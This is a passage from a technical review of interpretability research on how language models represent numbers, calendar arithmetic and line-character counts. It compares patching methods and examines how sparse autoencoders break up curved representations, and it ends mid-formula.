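To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with a different first number, a′ + b. At the token for a′, they replaced the activation at one layer with the fitted activation for a, and measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose. They compared this with inserting the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a fitted polynomial of degree nine. The table covers addition and five other tasks. For each task, it gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J with the real activation, and the largest with each other replacement as a percentage of that.

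| Task | Real activation (rise in logit) | Nine components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

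For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, while the principal components recover 74%. PCA keeps the most variance possible in nine dimensions, so the helix retains less of the activation but more of what the model uses to add. The helix does worse than PCA on three of the other tasks, which suggests that the activations contain structure the formula leaves out.

The remainder task shows a weakness in the measure. A degree-nine polynomial cannot alternate between odd and even a hundred times, yet it has 90% of the effect of the real activation. The measure uses only the logit of the correct answer, so a patch that raised the logits of "0" and "1" equally would still score well.

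Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran a control that was missing from the weekday edits, fitting the helix to the numbers in a shuffled order. The patch then had no useful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to work for every arrangement. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix dimensions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

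These results are good evidence that the model reads numbers from something close to a helix when it adds, but they do not show what it does with the helix.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use the "clock" algorithm, which other researchers first described in one-layer networks trained on modular addition. Each number has an angle on each circle, and the model adds two numbers by adding their angles.

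On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 27 + 35 can be computed by adding angles. The angle for 27 is 972°, or 252° after two full turns are removed. The angle for 35 is 1,260°, or 180° after three full turns are removed. They add up to 432°, or 72° after one full turn is removed, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle of period 100, 62 is 36° away from both 52 and 72, so a rough reading is enough to pick 62. The linear term separates 62 from 162.

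Adding the two activations does not add the angles. The cosine of the new angle is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

so the model needs to multiply, or do something equivalent. In the example, A is 252° and B is 180°, which gives (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, the cosine of 72°.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-function helix in a + b described the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

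The account also fits GPT-J's mistakes. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is ten too small 45.7% of the time and ten too large 27.9% of the time, so the last digit is usually right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that these errors come from a failure to carry. They also showed why a model might not rely on the linear term alone. They fitted a line to the number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

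However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication. They show that the angles of a and b go in and the angle of a + b comes out, but other procedures could produce the same result. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b fits the last token less well than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its gated MLPs, which multiply two separate readings of the activation, let it use other methods.

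### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" According to the paper, the model treats August as 8, computes 14 as it would in any other sum, and converts 14 into February, rather than rotating half a turn from August on the circle of months. The paper reaches the same conclusion for weekdays and hours of the day.

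The model's errors are a first, weak indication that it doesn't add months on a circle. It answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, but only 55% when the sum went past December. On a circle, December should be no harder to cross than any other month. However, in experiments by Engels and colleagues, the closely related Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month prompts right, and more than half of those crossed December, so the difficulty may depend on the wording of the question.

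To find where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by gradient descent. It looks for a matrix R, with k columns of length one at right angles to each other, such that replacing the original activation h₀ with

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

changes one chosen quantity in the model's answer. Here h₁ is the activation from another prompt. If R captures the starting month, then patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

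At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, the score was 93.4% for the starting month and 97.5% for the number of months to add. Just after the MLP, it was 85.2% for the answer. For weekdays, all three scores were above 98%. The pattern was similar but less clear for ordinary addition, where the scores were about 62% and 64% for the two inputs and 96.6% for the answer. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the inputs. But the scores don't show whether it produces 14 or February, because either would carry the right answer from one month question to another.

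### Moving answers between months and sums

To separate the two accounts, Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, using the combined answer subspaces that DAS had learned separately for the two tasks. If the subspace encodes 14, the model should answer "14" to the addition prompt, whatever the original numbers were. When they patched layer 18, the model gave the expected sum, or the expected sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, although a circle with one position per month would represent them identically.

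Even for month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The patch also worked in the other direction. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer to 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". Accuracy was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks, and close to the model's normal accuracy on the month task.

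To find the periods involved, they then trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the cosine and sine of 2π(a + b)/T for each period T from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the signal was more diffuse around 50 and 100. Without retraining, the same probes also traced circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the activations from month questions. All six periods divide 100, so the waves are identical for 14 and 114, which may be why the patch sometimes produced an extra 100.

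Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to change the model's answer. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and setting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edit worked on average across all tasks, but only when they made each circle's radius ten times its normal size, and it mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Such a large edit can move an activation well outside its normal range, so this result is weaker evidence than the patches between tasks.

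Much of the computation depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons whose outputs lie largely in the answer subspace for addition, then set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent, with calendar questions limited to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left on | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
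|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle that has the same period. In 17 of the 28 neurons, the gated MLP multiplies a reading that depends mainly on the starting hour by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The formula for cos(A + B) requires this kind of product, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Without the 28 neurons, accuracy is still well above guessing, so the model must have another way to reach many of the answers.

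### What remains of the weekday circle

The circle still seems to represent the input and, later, the answer. Feucht and colleagues recovered a circle at the token for the starting day or month across the model's layers. At the last token, they reliably found a circle for the answer only from layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues edited the starting day at its token, in earlier layers, so their results are compatible with base-10 addition. But their suggestion that a model might add by rotating the weekday circle now looks wrong, at least for Llama 3.1 8B.

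The missing circle at layer 18 would be weak evidence by itself, because the probe searched only the top five principal components and PCA had also missed the answer's circle in Mistral 7B. The argument for base-10 addition relies mainly on the patches between tasks.

The model may also use more of the input than the circle. The output of a neuron with period 2 depends on whether August is an odd- or even-numbered month, but no weighted sum of two coordinates on a twelve-month circle alternates from one month to the next. This information must come from other dimensions of the activation, or from MLPs that compute it from the position on the circle. The first possibility would fit Modell and colleagues' explanation for the extra dimensions of such circles.

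Weekdays fit the base-10 account less neatly than months. Patching from weekday questions into addition gave numbers four too high, as if Monday were 5 and not 1. Steering with the Fourier probes worked best with Saturday as 0, a result Feucht and colleagues could not explain well. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. The steering used only periods of 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish 10, 11 and 12 from 0, 1 and 2.

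The findings are also limited to one model and to questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral 7B, where editing the circle found by the SAE had worked, and they worded their questions differently from Engels and colleagues. Mistral may add in the same way, but the existing edits do not show whether it does.

### Patches that create their own pathway

Most of this evidence depends on patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change the output as expected even if the model does not normally use that subspace. This can happen when the patched direction is the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but does not affect the output, and a dormant direction, which can affect the output but barely varies on ordinary inputs. Patching then uses the variation in the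 disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

They illustrate this with a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third determines the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Patching the third value would have given the same output, but the second value is never 2 in normal use.

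Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model normally predicts "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the names, and measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's advantage over the other name. A reduction of 100% means the two names are equally likely.

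Patching the learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, which the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the entire MLP activation increased the preference by 8%. Patching a direction learned in the residual stream reduced it by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the corresponding removal. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject subspace patching. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem and recommend checking how much of the effect remains after removing the disconnected part.

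### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the recommended check can reject a good direction. In the small network, the third hidden value carries the signal, but the part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

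This figure depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one, and if we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5. But the check then also passes the misleading direction, because the network has only one output and the readable part of both directions therefore points the same way. The small network cannot show whether the check works in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

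Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP. Patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they take to mean that the method found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may contribute to the answer, so one that cuts the preference for the correct name by half still matters. Wu and colleagues reply that a drop in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as cutting the preference by about half. However, the model initially prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. Reducing the log odds by 46.7% would leave this at roughly 6.5 to 1, which is a large effect even though the answer stays the same.

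Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This would rule out that kind of overfitting but not a dormant pathway, which a learned direction could also activate on new examples.

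### Comparing the part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, because the latter involves no learning. They prove that the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, while patching the whole activation increased it by 8%, so the rest would increase it by roughly 55%.

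DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which rewards larger effects and so favours such parts. On the CausalGym benchmark, its median score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, training DAS to match the effect of actually switching the input. This removed most of the excess at the last activation before the output, across fourteen models. A learned subspace that outperforms the whole activation is therefore not better evidence of where the model represents a concept.

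The helix does well by these standards, except on the remainder task, where it had a larger effect than the real activation. For addition, its effect stayed below that of the real activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the activations without training it to change the output. Their patch also replaced the whole activation at the token, so it did not combine part of one activation with the rest of another.

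Feucht and colleagues trained DAS with cross-entropy, so their scores call for more caution. Their weekday subspaces have eight dimensions, although the averages for seven days can differ along at most six. They tested on 512 new pairs of prompts but drew them from the same set of questions as the training pairs, so the scores give little evidence of how well DAS works on days or months left out of training.

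The patches between tasks are more convincing, because DAS was never trained to make a patch from a month question produce "14" in an addition prompt. A dormant pathway could disrupt the answer, but it is unlikely to supply a different correct sum for each question. Patching the whole activation would be a poor baseline, because it might also carry over the information that the question asks for a month. A better control would train DAS the same way on shuffled answers and measure how often the resulting subspaces still transfer the correct sum.

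## The curve that counts characters in a line

Unlike the numbers in an addition prompt, the number of characters in a line of text does not appear in the input, so Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute it before using it. Gurnee and colleagues traced this count from the individual tokens to the predicted line break.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a document, a model must predict a newline token wherever the next word would not fit. One of the study's prompts has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". This last line has 42 characters. The word "aluminum" and the space before it would bring it to 51, so the next token should be a newline. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

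The model receives each token as an integer that doesn't encode the token's length. To predict a newline, it therefore has to learn how long every token is, add up the lengths since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to newlines in the right places.

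### Ten latents and one curve

The dictionary in this study has 10 million latents and comes from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but has latents that can span several layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two of the latents are active.

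PCA on the average activations at layer 2 gave the twisting curve described earlier, which lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace. To compare this curve with the ten latents, the researchers rebuilt the activations from those latents alone and averaged them at each count. The rebuilt curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions. Ten latents are therefore enough to describe 150 counts, because counts that fall between two neighbouring latents differ in how strongly they activate each one.

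The agreement is informative because the crosscoder was trained without the counts, although the researchers used them to select the ten latents. The model's count is only approximate. Probes trained after layer 1 had a root-mean-square error of five characters.

### Why the curve ripples

If the counts lay along a straight line, wide spacing would make the activations for high counts enormous, and narrow spacing would let noise blur neighbouring counts. Transformers also rescale activations before most computations, and after rescaling, even a very long line of points spans at most 180° of angle. A curve that bends through a few dimensions avoids both the enormous activations and the blurring, without needing a separate dimension for each count.

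Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the compromise with 150 unit vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to the rest. This arrangement needs 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the waves that complete one and two cycles around the ring. If each vector is similar only to its very closest neighbours, these components have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two points an angle θ apart is approximately

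s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

On an ordinary circle of radius one, the similarity would be cos θ, which falls to zero at 90°. In the five-dimensional version, s falls to zero at 72°, and neighbouring points are about 1.4 times as far apart. But s then falls to −0.25 at about 104° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. These ripples, which the researchers call "ringing", remain because a few waves cannot add up to one narrow peak with zero everywhere else. The researchers found ringing in the cosine similarities between Haiku's average activations, between probes for different counts, and between the decoder directions of the ten latents.

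They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all others. The points settled into a rippled curve that looked like the seam of a baseball in three dimensions. The curves that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours, dates and years also look like this.

These models show that ripples are the best solution to a simplified problem, but they don't show that Haiku's training solved that problem. Curves can also appear in principal-component plots simply because the data vary smoothly. Stronger evidence comes from how Haiku builds and uses the curve.

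### Building the count from token lengths

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. A head uses linear maps to compute a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token. The larger the dot product of a query and a key, the more information the head copies from that earlier token.

For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head puts all its attention on the last newline, then spreads it over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far. The head's output corresponds to this number times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output supports counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the newline, its default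 estimate is about 40 characters.

The output of each head in the first layer lies almost along a single ray. The heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so the sum of their outputs bends into a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

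### Turning one curve against another

Newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. In the residual stream, the probe for a count of 60 is most similar to the probe for a width of 60, but the cosine similarity of such pairs is only about 0.25. The researchers passed the count probes through the query weights of one attention head and the width probes through its key weights. The best cosine similarities rose to almost 1, and each count was most similar to a slightly larger width. Doing the same with a random head in the same layer produced almost no structure.

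A single circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose a count i has the angle ωi and a line width k has the angle ωk, where ω is the angle per character. If the head turns the count forward by ωε, the dot product becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when the number of characters remaining, k − i, equals ε. The same rotation therefore works for every line width. If the counts and widths lay along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i times k. This grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line.

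To slide a curve made of several waves along itself, the head has to turn each wave by its own angle. Most rippled curves, including the simulated ones, have no linear map that does this, but Haiku's curve has one, at least approximately. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

Gurnee and colleagues call these heads boundary heads. One of them responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it cannot measure the number remaining by itself. The model combines three heads with different offsets. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in a plane that holds 92% of the variance for characters remaining.

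### Comparing the room left with the next word

About 90% of the way through the model, the researchers averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining in the line and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The averages for each quantity form a curve that does not bend much, and the two curves lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the model adds the two vectors, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the next token fits from those where it does not. The model does not need to rotate either curve because only the sign of the difference matters.

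On real text, this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a position where a newline belongs above one where it does not 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word, because the labels are based on the actual next word.

This is the least complete part of the account. Haiku does not seem to shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit on the line. Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how Haiku handles words that take several tokens.

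### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count curve, the researchers removed the top principal components of the average activations at one early layer. Prediction became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values c, with

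x* = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation over all tokens with count c. They applied this edit to the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the part in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar edit in the plane for characters remaining also changed the newline prediction. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in plots.

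The edit leaves the rest of the activation in place, unlike the weekday edits of Engels and colleagues. It also involves no search for directions with large effects, so it is less exposed to the problem Makelov and colleagues described. Its main weakness is that it covers only one prompt. The averages could also include other properties that vary with the count, such as the number of words in the line.

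### Inputs that disrupt the count

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict which inputs would make the model miscount. They noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the string @@ in git diffs, which list changes to code. In a diff, it might make sense to start counting a line's characters after that string. They inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the model failed to predict the newline.

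Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79, usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs, including @@, >>, }} and ||, were much more disruptive. The effect tended to be larger for pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads.

Such strings might also make the model treat the text as code, which has different rules for line breaks. But @@ had a similar effect when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. Haiku's answer depended on the length of the text after @@, as expected if the count had started there.

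### How much had to be known in advance

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They did not know that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only at newlines. They found these quantities through the latents, but dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only on the rewrapped text.

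The method therefore depended on a variable that a program could calculate for every token. Without those values as labels, the researchers could not have computed the averages for PCA and would have had no simple way to tell the latents apart. Gurnee and colleagues say the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult to apply to concepts that are harder to parameterise. They also do not establish how Haiku combines earlier lines of different lengths into one estimate of the width.

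### The count in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same structure in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks each model predicted, the R² of the best linear probe for the count, and the variance that three principal components explain at the same layer. Some accuracies are ranges because T-Tech gives only a range for that model family.

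| Model | Line breaks predicted | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (family) | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (family) | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 despite having fewer parameters, so T-Tech suggest that exposure to formatted text matters more than size. The low R² for Gemma-3-4B doesn't necessarily mean its count is poor, since a linear probe measures only how well the count fits a straight line. The curves are simpler than Haiku's, with most of the variance in three dimensions. The count is usually clearest in layers 3 to 6 rather than the first two.

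However, all the documents had the same line width, so the number of characters since the last newline and the number remaining always add up to 150. A curve for one would therefore look like a curve for the other. T-Tech's evidence is also correlational.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, looked for the comparison step in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences of a set number of words and found three attention heads at layer 18 whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. They also gave it several random strings of equal length. In these heads, the keys for the target length and the queries for the current position lie on similar curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. For two of the heads, the keys and queries match best when the position roughly equals the target length. When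 Dunefsky and colleagues patched the tokens that end the earlier strings, the model ended the next string near the patched length. The patching shows where the model stores the length, but the evidence that it compares the two curves comes from similarities and plots.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the curve itself in Llama 3.1 8B. Three components at layer 5 accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the average activations. Removing them sharply increased the error in where the model placed line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

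They then trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations toward an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it more, to 4.6 characters, but barely changed how well the activations fit the helix. The R² of the fit rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on the helix.

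Patching the cleaner helix from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9 characters. Todd and colleagues found the same pattern with the base-10 circles that Llama uses for month sums. Training on ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but patching the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. So training on a shape must also change the activation outside the target subspace, and much of the improvement depends on those changes.

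## How sparse autoencoders break up a curve, and how latents are regrouped

Gurnee and colleagues had labels for the character count, but most concepts have no labels, so researchers have to work out from the SAE itself which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by comparing their decoder directions, and found few circles. Bhalla and colleagues studied how an SAE breaks up a curve, and concluded that comparing decoder directions is often the wrong way to group latents.

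### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose a manifold has embedding dimension k. In principle, k decoder directions are enough to reconstruct all of it. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures the manifold with precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the latents in S, zᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The same few latents then act as coordinates for the whole manifold.

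In shattering, each latent is active only on its own piece of the manifold, as if each day of the week had its own latent. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular place. A larger manifold needs more latents, whatever its embedding dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so neighbouring sets overlap heavily. No group of k latents accounts for the whole manifold.

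All three can have the same low reconstruction error, but they look very different to someone who inspects latents one at a time. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One latent, labelled as cold weather and its effects, is active at one end of the temperature curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat, at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but you couldn't learn from either one that the model has a temperature scale.

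The definition of capture is slightly too strict for some shapes, because latent activations are never negative. Two latents at right angles can only reach a quarter of their plane. A bias term can shift a circle into that quarter if the circle is present in every input, as in the toy experiment by Engels and colleagues. But few tokens are about weekdays, and the same bias applies to all the others, so it can't be set to suit the weekday circle. A circle around the origin that appears only occasionally needs at least three latents, one more than the definition allows.

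### When capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from low reconstruction error under certain conditions. Let μ be the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its decoder directions. The theorem assumes that the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span the manifold's subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a plane, 1/5 for three dimensions and 1/11 for Haiku's six-dimensional representation of character count.

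The idealised decoder uses the trained SAE's directions but chooses latents for each input by orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, refitting all the coefficients each time. A real SAE computes every latent's activation in a single step, so it may choose different latents from the same dictionary. The proof also allows negative coefficients, which an SAE does not.

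The limit on coherence rules out the dictionaries that would break up a plane. Among any three lines in a plane, at least two are within 60° of each other, so the absolute cosine between them is at least 1/2. A dictionary with μ below 1/3 therefore has at most two directions in any plane. Real dictionaries exceed this limit. Engels and colleagues found many latents in Mistral 7B's dictionary with cosine similarities of at least 0.5. The theorem therefore describes a dictionary that could capture a manifold, but gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

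Some SAEs use a dictionary of points instead of directions, and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few of these points, called landmarks. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such landmarks cannot separate manifolds that occur together. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, any landmark close to it has to represent a particular pair, such as Tuesday and red. Seven days and ten hues would need about 70 landmarks, whereas separate sets for days and hues would need 17 in total.

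### Known shapes in 128 dimensions

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues generated activations from manifolds they had chosen. They used eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

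They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of its largest latent activations, here between 3 and 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they selected decoder directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance in the manifold's true contribution. They then kept only those latents and measured how much of the contribution the SAE still reconstructed. If an SAE captures a circle, two latents should be nearly enough to reconstruct it.

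The score peaked at about four active latents. Bhalla and colleagues describe a progression from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of active latents increases. With many active latents, each point activated redundant ones, and individual latents became less specific.

The peak at four active latents doesn't fit well with the definition of capture. The manifolds have an average of 2.6 embedding dimensions, so capturing four manifolds at once would take ten or eleven active latents, but an SAE with four has only one per manifold. The score measures how well a small group of latents reconstructs the manifold on average, and a group can do fairly well without all its latents being active together.

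The test may also be easier than a real model in one respect, because the embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to about 126, just under the 128 available. This is not superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, although random subspaces overlap somewhat.

### Capture in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs of five standard designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The researchers then collected activations for nine concepts, including colours, temperatures, ages, years and weekdays, mostly by filling in a template such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside".

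Bhalla and colleagues selected latents for each concept one at a time, as before. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the embedding dimension, then levelled off. No SAE design seemed to represent each manifold with its own compact group of latents, and they conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

However, some of the additional latents may be unrelated to the manifold. The weekday prompts also vary the time of day, and the data for formality and sentence length consist of ordinary sentences that differ in many ways. If the researchers did not remove this variation, the SAE would need more latents to reconstruct it, even if it had captured the concept perfectly. The result is averaged over manifolds and appears only in a plot, so readers cannot tell how many of the additional latents come from concepts whose data vary less in other ways.

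The researchers also plotted tuning curves, which show how strongly each latent is active at each value of a concept. When the concept was the calendar year, most SAEs had some latents that were active at every tenth year and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 3 covers a small part of a circle with period 10 but the whole length of the timeline. This combination of a circle and a line resembles the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers. The pattern may also have a simpler cause, because Llama 3.1 splits a year such as 1983 into the tokens "198" and "3", and a latent active at the final token could just be detecting the digit.

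For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the space of the top three principal components, including points away from the curve, and recorded which latent was most active at each. Different latents were most active around different days. How an SAE breaks up the week depends partly on its design. TopK SAEs divided the space mainly by angle, while SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations divided it along straight boundaries.

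### Grouping latents by when they are active

If the latents that cover a manifold need not point in similar directions, researchers can instead look at which ones are active together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom had earlier found that most latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that were active together more often than expected by chance and mapped out interpretable subspaces. The clusters became smaller as the dictionary grew.

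A simple count of joint activations has two weaknesses. A latent that is active on most tokens will occur with everything, and two unrelated concepts may occur together because they share a topic. Bhalla and colleagues try to remove both effects with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They replace each latent's activation with a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the distribution

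p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ),

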